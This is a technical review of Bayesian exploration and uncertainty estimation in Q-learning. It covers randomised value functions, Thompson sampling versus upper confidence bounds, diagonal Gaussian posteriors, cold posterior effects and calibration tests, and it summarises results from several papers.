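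If both true values are 0, then 0.56 is an overestimate. But if the posterior is correct, the true values differ from their means by unknown amounts, and the larger of the two averages 0.56. The largest sampled value is then an unbiased estimate of what an agent could obtain once it had learned which action was best. DQN's largest mean underestimates that value, but it is correct for an agent that has to choose now, without learning more.

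In *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, Özalp (2026) defines overestimation as the gap between the average updated value and the update of the average value. By this definition, the whole excess from sampling counts as overestimation. Özalp proves an upper limit on the gap that grows with the variance of the value estimate, and corrects for the gap by subtracting from each target a multiple of the standard deviation due to randomness in one-step targets. Özalp argues against using epistemic uncertainty for this correction because doing so would discourage the agent from visiting unfamiliar states and actions.

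Theory provides some guidance on how much optimism a target should have. Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025), in *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*, study a tabular agent with an independent Gaussian for each action value. If every target were an unbiased measurement with variance σ², the posterior after n visits would have variance σ²/n, and the next mean would follow from a learning rate of 1/n. Bootstrapped targets are biased, however, especially early in training. Agrawal and colleagues therefore add an entropy term to the variational objective, which changes the learning rate to

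(H + 1)/(H + n)

where H is the number of steps in an episode. With H = 10 and n = 100, the rate is 0.1 instead of 0.01. The mean soon loses the influence of the first, poorly informed targets, while the posterior variance remains σ²/n.

Choosing the targets was harder, because an optimistic estimate at the first step may require optimism at all H steps. If each sampled value is at least as high as the true value with probability p, this argument gives a probability of only pᴴ, or about one in 100 million when p = 0.16 and H = 10. Taking the maximum of J samples for each action makes optimism likely, but Agrawal and colleagues believe the errors could then grow in proportion to the square root of Jᴴ, a factor of about 1,000 when J = 2 and H = 20.

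They solve this by finding the action with the highest mean and using the largest of several samples of its value as the target. The agent still acts on one sample per action. They prove that the total reward lost grows roughly as H²√(SAT) for S states, A actions and T time steps, which is within a factor of about H of the best possible rate. The proof compensates for errors in later values by setting the variance to 64H³/(n + 1). With H = 10 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the initial standard deviation is about 250, although no action value can exceed 10. In their experiments, the simple version with a single sampled maximum did better than the version they could analyse.

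### What the posterior describes

Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021), in *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, argue that the posterior of a model-free agent with bootstrapped targets describes uncertainty about the Bellman operator's output, not about action values. The agent's labels are r + γQ(s′, a′; ω), where ω is a particular set of target weights, so the average label is the result of applying the Bellman operator once to the network with those weights.

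For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an action always gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state whose true value is 10, but the target network gives that state a value of 0. Every label is then 1. With enough data, the posterior for the action's value concentrates at 1, while the true value is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The posterior is correct about the Bellman update of the current target network, but its small variance doesn't measure that network's error.

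The posterior therefore depends on ω, and the agent still has to find target weights for which the network's output matches its own posterior mean. Fellows and colleagues do this with a fast update that fits the posterior to the current targets and a slow update that moves the target weights towards the result. This gives a Bayesian reason for using target networks that lag behind the main network. The second set of weights would be unnecessary if the labels were measurements of the action values.

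They prove that, with enough data and under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the true Bellman update or the closest one the network can represent. Their method converged to the correct solution in a well-known example where ordinary temporal-difference learning diverges.

The main experiments use an ensemble with random priors instead of a Gaussian over the weights. Each member has its own target network, so differences between members can pass from later states to earlier ones. Fellows and colleagues tested the ensemble on two continuous control tasks that penalise movement and give a reward only after a long sequence of actions. The ensemble solved both tasks with all five random seeds. A version that treated the posterior as a distribution over action values, and so had no separate target weights, failed both. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, also failed, though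 a modified form succeeded with one seed in five.

This comparison supports using lagged target weights, but not necessarily the Bayesian explanation for them. Target networks also stabilise ordinary DQN, which has no posterior, so the failures could have come from losing that stabilising effect alone.

The argument is also weaker against methods that observe rewards. With a fixed policy and a suitable noise model, Gaussian process temporal differences give a posterior over the values. The successor-feature method has a similar advantage, although its posterior is conditional on the learned features. The argument is strongest against methods such as KOVA and BDQN, which treat a target computed from fixed weights as data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that random priors add noise to the bootstrapped targets, and they now train the uncertainty separately from the reward estimate.

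HGPQ partly addresses this for episodes of fixed length. It starts from the known value at the end of the episode and works backwards, so the estimates for later steps, which are used in the targets for earlier ones, can become accurate first. Bloor and colleagues prove that its mean approaches the optimal action values throughout the explored region, provided that the data cover that region well and the model can represent every Bellman update. The proof also assumes that the kernel is fixed and that each target's noise variance is set when the target is collected, whereas the practical algorithm re-estimates both. With the kernel used in most of the experiments and no schedule that increases the noise variances, the error bound goes to zero only if the state and action together have at most three dimensions.

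## Choosing actions from the weight distribution

An agent with a Gaussian over its weights can explore by drawing new action values at every step, by drawing one set of weights and acting on it for a whole episode, or by adding a multiple of each action value's standard deviation to its mean. All three can use the same covariance matrix, but they behave very differently when a reward is many steps away.

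### Drawing values, drawing weights and adding a bonus

An agent that draws action values computes a mean and a variance for each action, draws one number from each Gaussian and takes the action with the highest draw. TAGI-DQN does this and gets all the means and variances from a single forward pass. With the linear formula gᵀPg, the agent needs a separate gradient for each action, so a game with four actions takes four backward passes per step.

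Drawing each action's value separately ignores any error that the actions share. Suppose that in the two-feature example w₁ has mean 0 and variance 9, while w₂ is known to be 0.5. The value at (1, 1) is then 1 higher than the value at (1, −1), whatever w₁ is. An agent that draws the two values independently picks the worse action 41% of the time. An agent that draws the weights always picks the better one, because both values use the same draw of w₁.

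Drawing weights takes little computation if the covariance is diagonal, because the agent needs only one random number per weight and then runs the network as usual. A full covariance requires a matrix square root, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of weights. The square root is trivial to compute for a last layer of 512 units, but would take about 10¹⁷ operations for the 680,000 weights of the 2013 DQN.

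An upper confidence bound uses the same means and variances as separate draws but is not random, so the agent's preferences change only when its estimates do. *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration* (2015) describes Thompson sampling as a randomised approximation to a well-tuned upper confidence bound.

Errors in the variance affect the two approaches differently. Suppose action A is known to be worth 1, while action B has an estimated value of 0 with a correct standard deviation of 1. Each try of B returns its value plus noise of variance 1, and B's estimate stays near 0. The table compares Thompson sampling with an upper bound that uses a multiplier of 1.6.

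| Standard deviation the agent uses | Thompson sampling: chance of trying B next | Upper bound: tries of B before the agent settles on A |
|---|---|---|
| Half the correct size | 2.3% | 0 |
| Correct | 16% | 2 |
| Twice the correct size | 31% | 10 |

When the standard deviation is half its correct value, the upper-bound agent never tries B, while the Thompson sampling agent still tries it about once in 44 steps.

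In practice, a narrower posterior than Bayes' rule prescribes often works better. Van der Vaart and colleagues raised the posterior density to the power 1/T, which for a Gaussian multiplies the covariance by T. They tuned their agent on the MinAtar version of Breakout at T = 1, the correct Bayesian setting, and then lowered T without retuning. Scores rose as T fell, even on Breakout. On Deep Sea, an ensemble of networks trained at T = 0, where each network finds the best fit, also did better than samples from the full posterior. The researchers suspect that the assumed prior and noise distribution are wrong, in which case T = 1 would not give the right amount of uncertainty.

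### Why the timing of the draws matters

On a 20 × 20 Deep Sea grid, the diver has to move right 19 times in a row to reach the treasure. If it moves right with probability 90% at each step, independently of the other steps, it reaches the treasure in 13.5% of episodes. If that probability is 50%, the chance falls to one in 524,288.

A shared weight can make the choices depend on each other. Suppose the advantage of moving right over moving left in the i-th cell on the path is

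w₀ + wᵢ

where all the cells share w₀, and wᵢ affects only cell i. All 20 weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In any one cell, a sampled advantage is positive half the time. An agent that draws new weights at every step therefore moves right all the way in one episode out of 524,288.

An agent that keeps one draw for the whole episode succeeds if w₀ is larger than every −wᵢ. The numbers w₀, −w₁, …, −w₁₉ are 20 independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest, and the agent succeeds in one episode out of 20. Both agents have the same mean and variance for every action value and differ only in when they draw. If the cells shared no weight, keeping the draw would not help, as Janz and colleagues pointed out for independent beliefs.

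Blundell and colleagues drew new weights for every decision, which is reasonable in a bandit problem. In problems with delayed rewards, drawing once per episode is more common. EVE uses this schedule on Deep Sea, and *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) applies it to an ensemble by picking one member at the start of each episode.

Training during an episode can also disturb the plan, because it changes the weights the agent is acting on. Vashishtha avoids this by training the network only between episodes, with about half as many gradient steps as an episode has time steps.

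Choosing when to redraw the weights is harder when episodes are long. An Atari game can last thousands of steps, and an agent that keeps one poor draw throughout learns little about the alternatives. BDQN redraws the weights at fixed intervals, so they can change partway through a game.

### What a diagonal covariance keeps and loses

The weights in the Deep Sea example have a diagonal covariance, but the sampled advantages still have a correlation of 0.5 because they share w₀. In general, if weight i has variance vᵢ, the covariance between the values of two inputs x and x′ is

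sum of vᵢ · xᵢ · x′ᵢ

For a network, the gradients of the Q-values with respect to the weights replace the features. A diagonal covariance therefore preserves correlations between the values of states that use the same weights, but discards the correlations between weights that the agent has learned from data.

Suppose the agent observes 100 targets for the advantage in the first cell, with noise variance 1 and an average of 0. Under the exact posterior, w₀ + w₁ then has almost no variance, but w₀ still has a variance of 0.50, because w₁ can offset any error in it. The other 18 advantages share this uncertainty, and a single draw of the weights makes them all positive with probability 1.7%.

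The best diagonal Gaussian under the variational loss gives w₀ a variance of 1/101. The sampled advantages in the other 18 cells are then nearly independent, and the chance that all of them are positive falls to about one in 110,000, compared with one in 262,144 if they were fully independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The agent therefore loses most of its ability to follow a plan through cells it has never visited, even though the sampled advantage in each of those cells still has a variance of about 1.

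### Randomised least-squares value iteration

Randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI) applies these ideas to a linear value function, for which the Gaussian posterior has a closed form. Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014), in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, describe a version with separate weights for each time step of an episode. Before each episode, the agent works backwards from the last time step:

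1. For every stored transition at this time step, it computes a target from the observed reward plus the highest sampled value in the next state. After the last step, the next value is 0.
2. It computes the posterior mean and covariance of this step's weights from those targets.
3. It draws one set of weights from the resulting Gaussian.
4. It moves to the previous time step and uses the drawn weights in the targets there.

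The agent then plays the whole episode greedily on the drawn weights and adds the new transitions to its data.

Each sampled value function provides its own targets, so uncertainty about a later action's value also makes the values of the actions leading to it uncertain, even if the agent has tried those actions many times.

An agent can also draw from the posterior without computing a covariance matrix. It adds a random number with variance σ² to each target, draws a set of weights θ̂ from the prior, and finds the weights that minimise

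sum of (y + z − x·θ)²/σ² + ‖θ − θ̂‖²/λ

where z is the noise added to that target. For a linear model with fixed targets, the solution has exactly the posterior distribution. In the two-feature example with one target of 1 at (1, 1), suppose the agent draws z = 0.6 and θ̂ = (0.8, −0.3). The solution is about (1.17, 0.07). The value at (1, −1) is 1.1, the same as under θ̂, because no data have tested that direction.

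Osband and colleagues (2017) use this approach and point out that a version that repeatedly updates one value function must keep the same noise z throughout the calculation. If it drew new noise for each backward step, optimistic and pessimistic draws for the same action would partly cancel, and the first action would be less likely to look attractive.

### The regret bound

Suppose each episode has H steps, with X possible states at each step and A actions. The 2017 paper proves that RLSVI's regret over L episodes, measured against the best policy, grows at most as

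H² √(XAL)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The loss per episode therefore falls towards zero as 1/√L. The 2014 paper had given a bound of the same order.

The proof first shows that the Gaussian noise is large enough to make the sampled values optimistic, meaning that the highest sampled value in the starting state is, on average, at least as high as the best achievable value. The regret is then at most the gap between the reward the sampled value function predicts and the reward the agent collects. This gap is the sum of the errors in the states the agent visits, and those visits provide data that reduce the errors.

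The theorem makes several strong assumptions:

- The agent has a separate weight for every action in every state at every time step, so it does not generalise.
- Rewards are 0 or 1, and the environment is a random draw from a prior in which the outcomes of different actions are independent.
- The agent stores every transition and refits all its weights before each episode.
- The noise variance is 3H², and the prior mean of every action value is H, the highest possible return.

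With H = 20, the assumed noise has a standard deviation of about 35, although no return can exceed 20. Osband and colleagues used a variance 75 times smaller and a prior mean of 0 for their tabular Deep Sea experiments. The smaller variance sped up learning, and the optimistic prior made almost no difference.

The bound is too loose to predict how long learning takes on a small grid. With constants and logarithms ignored, it implies that the average loss on a 20 × 20 Deep Sea grid falls below 0.5 after about 26 million episodes, while random actions would find the chest in about one million. On a 50 × 50 grid, the bound gives 2.5 billion episodes, and random actions would need about 10¹⁵. These figures are only illustrative, because Deep Sea is not a typical draw from the theorem's prior. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) analyses the worst case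 instead of an average over environments.

RLSVI learns much faster than this in experiments. In the 2014 paper, the researchers tested it on a chain of 50 states in which only an unbroken run to the right led to a reward. With ten features, it consistently learned the best policy in about 500 episodes. The features made the task easier, however, because the researchers had built them so that a linear combination could represent the true action values.

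### From linear features to deep networks

The regret bound does not cover deep networks, or even linear models that generalise across states. A deep network learns its features during training, so at any given time they may be unable to represent the true action values. Osband and colleagues tested a mild form of this problem by adding random errors to the features on a 20 × 20 Deep Sea grid. RLSVI tolerated small errors but failed with large ones, and it tolerated larger errors when it had more features.

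Refitting is another obstacle, because RLSVI solves a new regression on all its data before each episode, whereas a deep Q-network continues training from its current weights on small batches. A few gradient steps on newly perturbed targets would not produce an independent draw from the posterior. The 2017 paper therefore trains several networks in parallel, each with its own fixed perturbation of the data, and selects actions with one of them in each episode.

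An optimistic prior is also hard to transfer from a table to a network. A table can start every entry at H, and each entry stays there until the agent tries that action in that state. Training a network on one state changes the values of others, so the initial optimism can disappear in states the agent has never seen.

Even with linear features, the result depends on the assumed variances. Osband and colleagues varied them on a 20 × 20 grid and ran each setting for 5,000 episodes with ten random seeds. A prior variance that was too small could prevent learning altogether, while a very large one did no harm. Small noise variances worked best when rewards were deterministic. When the researchers added noise with variance 1 to every reward, an agent that assumed much less noise could settle on a poor policy and never open the chest. Assuming too much noise slowed learning but did not stop it.

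### Active learning with a Kalman filter

Geist and Pietquin tested whether the variances from Kalman temporal differences could help an agent choose informative actions. Their agent picks each action with a probability proportional to the standard deviation of that action's value. For example, if three actions have standard deviations of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, their probabilities are 20%, 30% and 50%. The rule ignores the mean values, so it is useful only for collecting data. The unscented filter evaluates the action value at 61 weight vectors to find each standard deviation.

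The task is to balance a pendulum by pushing the cart beneath it left or right, or doing nothing. The agent receives a reward of −1 when the pendulum falls below horizontal and 0 otherwise. The value function is linear, with 30 features, and the filter keeps a full covariance matrix. One group of agents chose actions using the standard deviations of the actions' estimated values, and another chose them uniformly at random. Both groups used the same learning rule for 300 episodes. Every 25 episodes, Geist and Pietquin paused learning and measured how long the greedy policy kept the pendulum up, to a maximum of 3,000 steps.

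On average over 100 trials, the agents that used their uncertainty reached 1,500 steps after about 25 episodes, while the others needed about 50. The uncertainty-based agents' episodes lasted 11 steps instead of 10, but 10% more data cannot explain a gain this large. Both groups eventually performed equally well.

The experiment shows that the relative sizes of the variances contained useful information. The exact speed-up is less certain, because 25 and 50 episodes are consecutive evaluation points. Purely random actions are also a weak baseline, and episodes of about ten steps don't require much deep exploration. The rule would be unaffected if every standard deviation were ten times too large, so the result isn't evidence that their overall scale is correct.

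### Better exploration or better learning

A Bayesian agent can outperform DQN because it collects better data or because it learns more from the same data. Most large comparisons, including those of BDQN and TAGI-DQN with ordinary deep Q-learning, change both how the agent collects data and how it learns. The following comparisons come closer to separating the two effects.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed | Result |
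|---|---|---|---|
| KTD and Q-learning on the pendulum | Data and features | Learning rule | KTD learned to balance the pendulum; Q-learning managed a few tens of steps |
| KOVA and Adam in a maze | Epsilon-greedy exploration | Optimiser | KOVA had a higher success rate |
| KTD with two ways of choosing actions | Learning rule and features | Actions | Uncertainty roughly halved the episodes needed |
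| EVE with sampled weights or epsilon-greedy actions | Learning rule, including sampled targets | Actions | Sampled weights explored better |
| RLSVI and epsilon-greedy value iteration on Tetris | Features and type of regression | Actions and targets | RLSVI learned faster and scored higher |

The first comparison isolates learning best, because both algorithms learned from the same randomly generated episodes. The maze comparison keeps only the exploration rule the same. An agent that learns faster soon acts differently, so the two optimisers did not train on the same data.

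In the 2014 paper's Tetris experiment, RLSVI and an epsilon-greedy agent used the same 22 features, such as the height of each column. RLSVI averaged about 4,500 completed rows per game, while the epsilon-greedy agent averaged about 3,500, even with a tuned exploration schedule. In a simulated recommendation system, RLSVI also did better than an agent that used the same features but chose each action with probability proportional to its exponentiated value. These comparisons come close to testing exploration alone, but RLSVI also uses sampled values in its targets, so the agents in each comparison fit different targets.

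For deep networks, the EVE comparison by Schmitt and colleagues is the most direct evidence that acting on sampled weights helps. But Deep Sea strongly influences the score, so the size of the benefit could be quite different on ordinary tasks.

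## How accurate the uncertainty estimates are

An agent can earn a high score even if its variances are too large or too small, so scores alone don't show that its uncertainty estimates are accurate. Researchers can test accuracy more directly in several ways, but each has a weakness.

| Test | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | True action values with, say, 90% intervals | Requires the true values |
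| Correlation | Predicted standard deviations with actual errors | Requires the true values and ignores overall scale |
| Novelty | Uncertainty in visited and unvisited states | Ignores overall scale |
| Decisions | Rewards of agents that use the uncertainty | Also depends on how well the agent learns |

The most demanding test is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the agent's intervals. With a Gaussian posterior, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean. That interval contains only 59% of true values if the agent's standard deviation is half the correct size, and 99.9% if it is twice the correct size.

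Errors in opposite directions can also cancel when coverage is averaged over states. In the two-feature example after one target at (1, 1), the best diagonal Gaussian under the variational loss gives the action values at (1, 1) and (1, −1) a variance of 1 each, while the exact variances are 2/3 and 2. Its 90% intervals cover 96% of true values at (1, 1) and 76% at (1, −1). If three quarters of the test cases are at (1, 1), the overall coverage is 91%, close to the intended 90%. A useful test for exploration therefore has to report familiar and unfamiliar states separately.

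Dynamic programming gives the exact optimal values in a small task such as Deep Sea. In a larger task, a researcher can restart a simulator many times from the same state and action, follow the agent's policy and average the returns. If returns have a standard deviation of 10 and the agent reports a standard deviation of 0.5 for their mean, reducing the sampling error to 0.1 takes 10,000 runs for a single state and action. The average estimates the value of the current policy, whereas Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy.

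Checking intervals against individual returns takes less work, but it mostly tests the estimate of the observation noise. If returns have variance 25 and the value has variance 0.1, wrongly estimating the value variance as zero hardly changes the interval for a return.

Even a perfect posterior predicts only the typical size of an error, which limits how strongly its uncertainty can correlate with the actual errors. If two independent errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2, the second is larger in absolute size only 70% of the time. Novelty tests, such as Schmitt and colleagues' comparison of EVE's uncertainty with visit counts, don't need true values.

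An approximate posterior can fail these tests because the prior or likelihood is wrong, or because the approximation is poor. A slow sampling method can compute a reference posterior from the same prior and likelihood, and comparing the approximate posterior with this reference isolates the approximation error.

### Colder posteriors in Q-learning

If the prior and likelihood are right, the exact posterior should give the best predictions on average. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reported that deep networks in supervised learning predict better with a posterior narrower than the one Bayes' rule gives. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect, because the narrowing corresponds to a temperature below 1. Van der Vaart and colleagues found the same effect in Q-learning. It is more surprising there, because a narrow posterior should also weaken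 exploration.

One agent samples its weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the posterior in small random steps without assuming that the posterior is Gaussian. Ten chains run in parallel. The agent acts on one sampled network for several steps, then draws another. The algorithm scales the likelihood of each batch to the number of transitions observed so far, so the target posterior counts each transition only once, however often training reuses it.

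The researchers compared temperatures of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on four MinAtar games with 50 random seeds, and returns rose as the temperature fell. At T = 0, the ten chains become an ensemble of ten point estimates. This ensemble also outperformed the full posterior on Deep Sea, in tests at several grid sizes with 40 seeds and 200,000 episodes. Ten separately trained networks can still make different predictions for unfamiliar states, which may be why the agent still explored.

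Part of the effect could come from the widths assumed for the Gaussians. With a Gaussian prior and likelihood, cooling the posterior to temperature T is the same as multiplying both the noise variance and the prior variance by T. The tuned agent assumed standard deviations of 0.56 for the noise and 1.68 for the prior, so its posterior at T = 0.01 is the ordinary Bayesian posterior for standard deviations of 0.056 and 0.168. Van der Vaart and colleagues tuned the agent on Breakout with a 90-trial search whose ranges included both of these smaller values, but the search selected larger ones. The temperature results alone therefore can't show whether the Gaussians have the wrong shape or just the wrong width.

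### Testing the Gaussian prior

Van der Vaart and colleagues examined the shape of the prior by training ordinary Q-networks on 18 environments from Gymnax, a collection of small benchmark tasks, and pooling the second-layer weights. Large weights were more common than they would be under a Gaussian. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, fitted much better. Four standard deviations from the mean, the Laplace density is about 18 times the density of a Gaussian with the same variance.

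The researchers then replaced the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation, without any retuning. Over 30 seeds, the agent at T = 1 earned significantly higher returns on MinAtar. Because the standard deviation was the same, this is better evidence than the temperature results that the shape of the prior matters.

A learned prior helped more, nearly closing the gap between T = 1 and T = 0 in Space Invaders, Freeway and Asterix. The researchers fitted this prior, a flexible distribution with 11 parameters, to the trained weights of each layer, using only environments outside MinAtar. Neither new prior made much difference at T = 0, so the benefit did not come from better regularisation of the point estimates.

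The optimiser and the initial weights influence which weights training tends to find, so those weights are not quite the same as the ones that are plausible before seeing any data. The improvement on unseen games supports the learned prior as a practical choice. It doesn't establish that the resulting intervals cover the true values, because the study measured returns and the share of runs that solved Deep Sea rather than coverage.

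### Testing the Gaussian likelihood

The influence of a wrong prior fades as data accumulate, but a wrong likelihood can make the posterior too wide or too narrow no matter how much data the agent has. Dearden and colleagues used the central limit theorem to justify a normal distribution for returns, since a return is a sum of many rewards. Van der Vaart and colleagues object that rewards are sparse in many tasks, so many terms in the sum are zero, and that rewards within an episode depend on each other. The TD error is also the difference between two value estimates that contain many of the same future rewards, so it need not be normal even if both estimates are.

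Researchers trained Q-learning agents for 50 million steps on 19 Gymnax environments, collected 8,192 TD errors per run and repeated the experiment ten times. In every environment, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, rejected both a normal and a logistic distribution for the errors. The paper's appendix has "Laplace" in place of "logistic", so there is some doubt about which one they tested.

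With so many errors, the test can reject a normal distribution even when the gap is only about one percentage point, so rejection alone gives little information about how bad the fit is. It is more worrying that the shape of the distribution varied widely between environments, even after the researchers rescaled the errors to the same mean and standard deviation. The distribution also changed during training and was wider at the start.

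Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Gaussian Temporal Difference Error for Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, found similar departures from a Gaussian in actor-critic agents, with heavier tails later in training. They point out that their histograms pool errors from many states and actions. Pooling alone can create heavy tails. If half the states have normal errors with variance 1 and half have normal errors with variance 9, the pooled errors have a kurtosis of 4.9, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. In that case, a Gaussian model would be correct if it allowed each state its own noise variance, but most Q-learning methods assume a single variance.

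Kim and colleagues train their network to output a shape parameter for each state and action, which controls how heavy-tailed the assumed error distribution is. This improved returns in several settings but not all. They describe the weights they derive from the shape parameter as heuristics and do not present them as calibrated uncertainty.

Van der Vaart and colleagues also tested a likelihood meant to match the actual TD errors. For each MinAtar game, they fitted it to the errors of an already trained agent, then trained a new agent with it, over ten seeds. The temperature effect reversed, and T = 1 did better than T = 0 in every game except Asterix, where the agent learned nothing. But all these agents did much worse than those with the learned prior and an ordinary Gaussian likelihood.

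The likelihood is also the training loss, which probably explains the low returns. In Breakout, the trained agent's errors are much more sharply peaked than a normal distribution. A new agent makes larger errors, and a likelihood with this sharp peak can produce very large gradients for them. A distribution that fits the errors at the end of training can therefore work poorly as a training loss.

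### What a sampled posterior does not test

This study used Monte Carlo sampling, so its results concern the Gaussian prior and likelihood, not the Gaussian posterior used by KOVA, TAGI, EVE and BDQN. Imperfect sampling could have contributed to the temperature effect but is unlikely to explain all of it, because changing only the prior reduced the effect. Methods with a Gaussian posterior usually make the same assumptions about the prior and the noise, and approximating the posterior adds further error.

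A better prior may help such methods less. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors on three image classification datasets, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ and with three seeds. The prior hardly mattered, but the inference method mattered a great deal. Lowering the temperature clearly helped Bayes by Backprop and another variational method with diagonal Gaussians, while results for a diagonal Laplace approximation were mixed. Methods that train several interacting networks were less sensitive to temperature and generally performed better.

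The two studies are compatible. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier work found heavy-tailed priors useful with Monte Carlo sampling but nearly irrelevant with variational inference. Their own study also kept the width of each prior fixed and tested only classification. Still, a Q-learning method with a diagonal Gaussian posterior may not get the gains that van der Vaart and colleagues obtained from a Laplace prior.

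### Too uncertain about familiar inputs

A diagonal Gaussian can produce a cold posterior effect even if the prior and likelihood are exactly right. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove this for linear regression in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. Although the approximation never overestimates the variance of an individual weight, its predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never too small. In the two-feature example, the variance of the value is too large where the data lie and too small in the untested direction.

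Odgers and colleagues divide the diagonal method's variance by the exact variance along each principal direction of the posterior, and show that these ratios always average 1. In the example they are 1.5 and 0.5, and no single temperature corrects both. Lowering the temperature to 2/3 corrects the first variance but reduces the second to a third of its exact value, while raising it to 2 corrects the second but makes the first three times too large.

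The error at familiar inputs can be very large when a model has many weights. Suppose a model has 1,024 weights with prior variance 1, and the agent observes 100 targets with noise variance 1 at one input, whose feature vector has equal entries and length 1. The exact variance of the value falls from 1 to 0.01, but the diagonal method gives 0.91. It also gives 0.91 for an input whose feature vector has length 1 and is orthogonal to the first, where the correct variance is still 1. If the two inputs correspond to two actions, an agent using the diagonal estimates would treat them as equally worth exploring.

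On several real regression datasets, with 500 fixed features, the diagonal method best matched the exact predictions at temperatures below 1 for familiar inputs and often at temperatures above 1 for unfamiliar ones. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks on the same sine curve, and the one with 512 units per layer was much less certain around the data than the one with 16.

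These results make it harder to interpret a performance gain from cooling. Cooling may improve the action values in familiar states, where most training takes place, while making the uncertainty estimates in unfamiliar states even less accurate.

### Uncertainty between clusters of data

An agent often knows two groups of states well and has never visited the states between them. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a diagonal Gaussian over its weights cannot always represent low uncertainty in both groups and high uncertainty between them. The theorem applies to two inputs on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it. At any point on that line closer to the origin than both inputs, the output variance is at most the sum of the variances at the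 two inputs. If the variance is 0.01 at each input, it cannot exceed 0.02 at these points, whatever the prior or optimiser.

The main reason is that independent output weights make the variance a sum of squared activations. With the first layer fixed,

Var(Q) = sum over units of Var(wᵢ)·hᵢ² + Var(b)

where hᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢ is its output weight and b is the output bias. Along a straight line, each hᵢ is either zero or changes linearly, so hᵢ² curves upwards and the sum cannot have a bump in the middle. Negative covariances between weights could create one, but a diagonal Gaussian leaves them out. The full proof also handles uncertainty in the first layer. Dropout has a similar limit. If it doesn't drop the inputs, the variance between two points cannot exceed the larger of the two variances at the ends.

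Networks with two or more hidden layers do not have this limit in principle. Foong and colleagues construct one in which one hidden unit determines the mean of the output and another determines its standard deviation, so a diagonal Gaussian can match any continuous mean and variance functions arbitrarily closely. In their experiments, training did not find such solutions. Between two clusters of data, the variational method and dropout often gave standard deviations about ten times too small, compared with exact inference in an infinitely wide network. At the clusters themselves, both methods gave somewhat too much uncertainty. Adding layers did not help. When training started from a Gaussian that already had the right uncertainty, optimising the variational loss removed it, so the loss is at least part of the cause.

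An active learning test showed the practical effect when predicting a quantity from 14 measurements of a ship's propulsion system. Each method started with five labelled examples and requested 50 more, always choosing the one with the highest predictive variance. The table gives errors on new data, scaled so that always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

| Method | Hidden layers | Examples chosen by uncertainty | Random examples |
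|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinitely wide network | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Exact inference, infinitely wide network | 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, active learning with the diagonal Gaussian kept choosing examples from the outer clusters and took none from the clusters nearest the centre. Using its uncertainty to collect data was worse than ignoring it. With four layers, using the uncertainty did no harm but brought no clear benefit. Foong and colleagues selected this dataset because they had seen active learning fail on it, so the results show that the problem can occur but don't measure how common it is.

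Later work suggests that restoring some of the covariances helps. *Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making* applies its low-rank filter, HiLoFi, to a one-dimensional dataset with a gap. After one pass through the data, the filter's uncertainty grew with distance from the observations, much as in a Gaussian process. The comparison was only visual, and the network learned from direct observations instead of bootstrapped targets.

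### The 2018 bandit comparison

Contextual bandits test how uncertainty affects decisions without the complication of bootstrapping. In *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) compared many approximate posteriors on problems made from real datasets. All agents with a posterior used Thompson sampling, and all neural agents had two hidden layers of 100 units. They ran each agent 50 times on each problem and ranked the agents by regret. The table gives the range of average ranks over several settings of each method. A lower rank is better, and choosing at random ranked 51st.

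| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Linear model, exact posterior | 13.9–28.3 |
| Linear model, best diagonal Gaussian under the variational loss | 14.3–26.1 |
| Linear model, exact covariance with off-diagonal entries removed | 27.9–37.3 |
| Neural network with a Bayesian last layer | 17.4–22.4 |
| Neural network, epsilon-greedy | 23.2–24.4 |
| Neural network, greedy | 28.7–30.7 |
| Neural network, Bayes by Backprop | 34.4–39.8 |

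In the linear results, a variational diagonal Gaussian performed about as well as the exact posterior, and beat it in a synthetic example with 20 actions, although its weight variances were too small. A diagonal Gaussian with the correct variance for every weight did badly, because its samples vary independently in many directions at once and often combine weights in ways the data have already ruled out. Accurate variances for individual weights therefore don't guarantee good decisions. This result doesn't transfer directly to TAGI, which also discards covariances but does so after every update, making its variances fall further.

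Bayes by Backprop did worse than an ordinary greedy network. Riquelme and colleagues traced much of this to incomplete training. On a linear model, the method improved with more training per step but never matched the exact solution of the same variational problem. The amount of training mattered far more than the diagonal approximation. A bandit agent must act before its variances have converged, and poor early choices then determine which data it receives. Deep Q-learning agents also act throughout training, often with only one update for every four actions.

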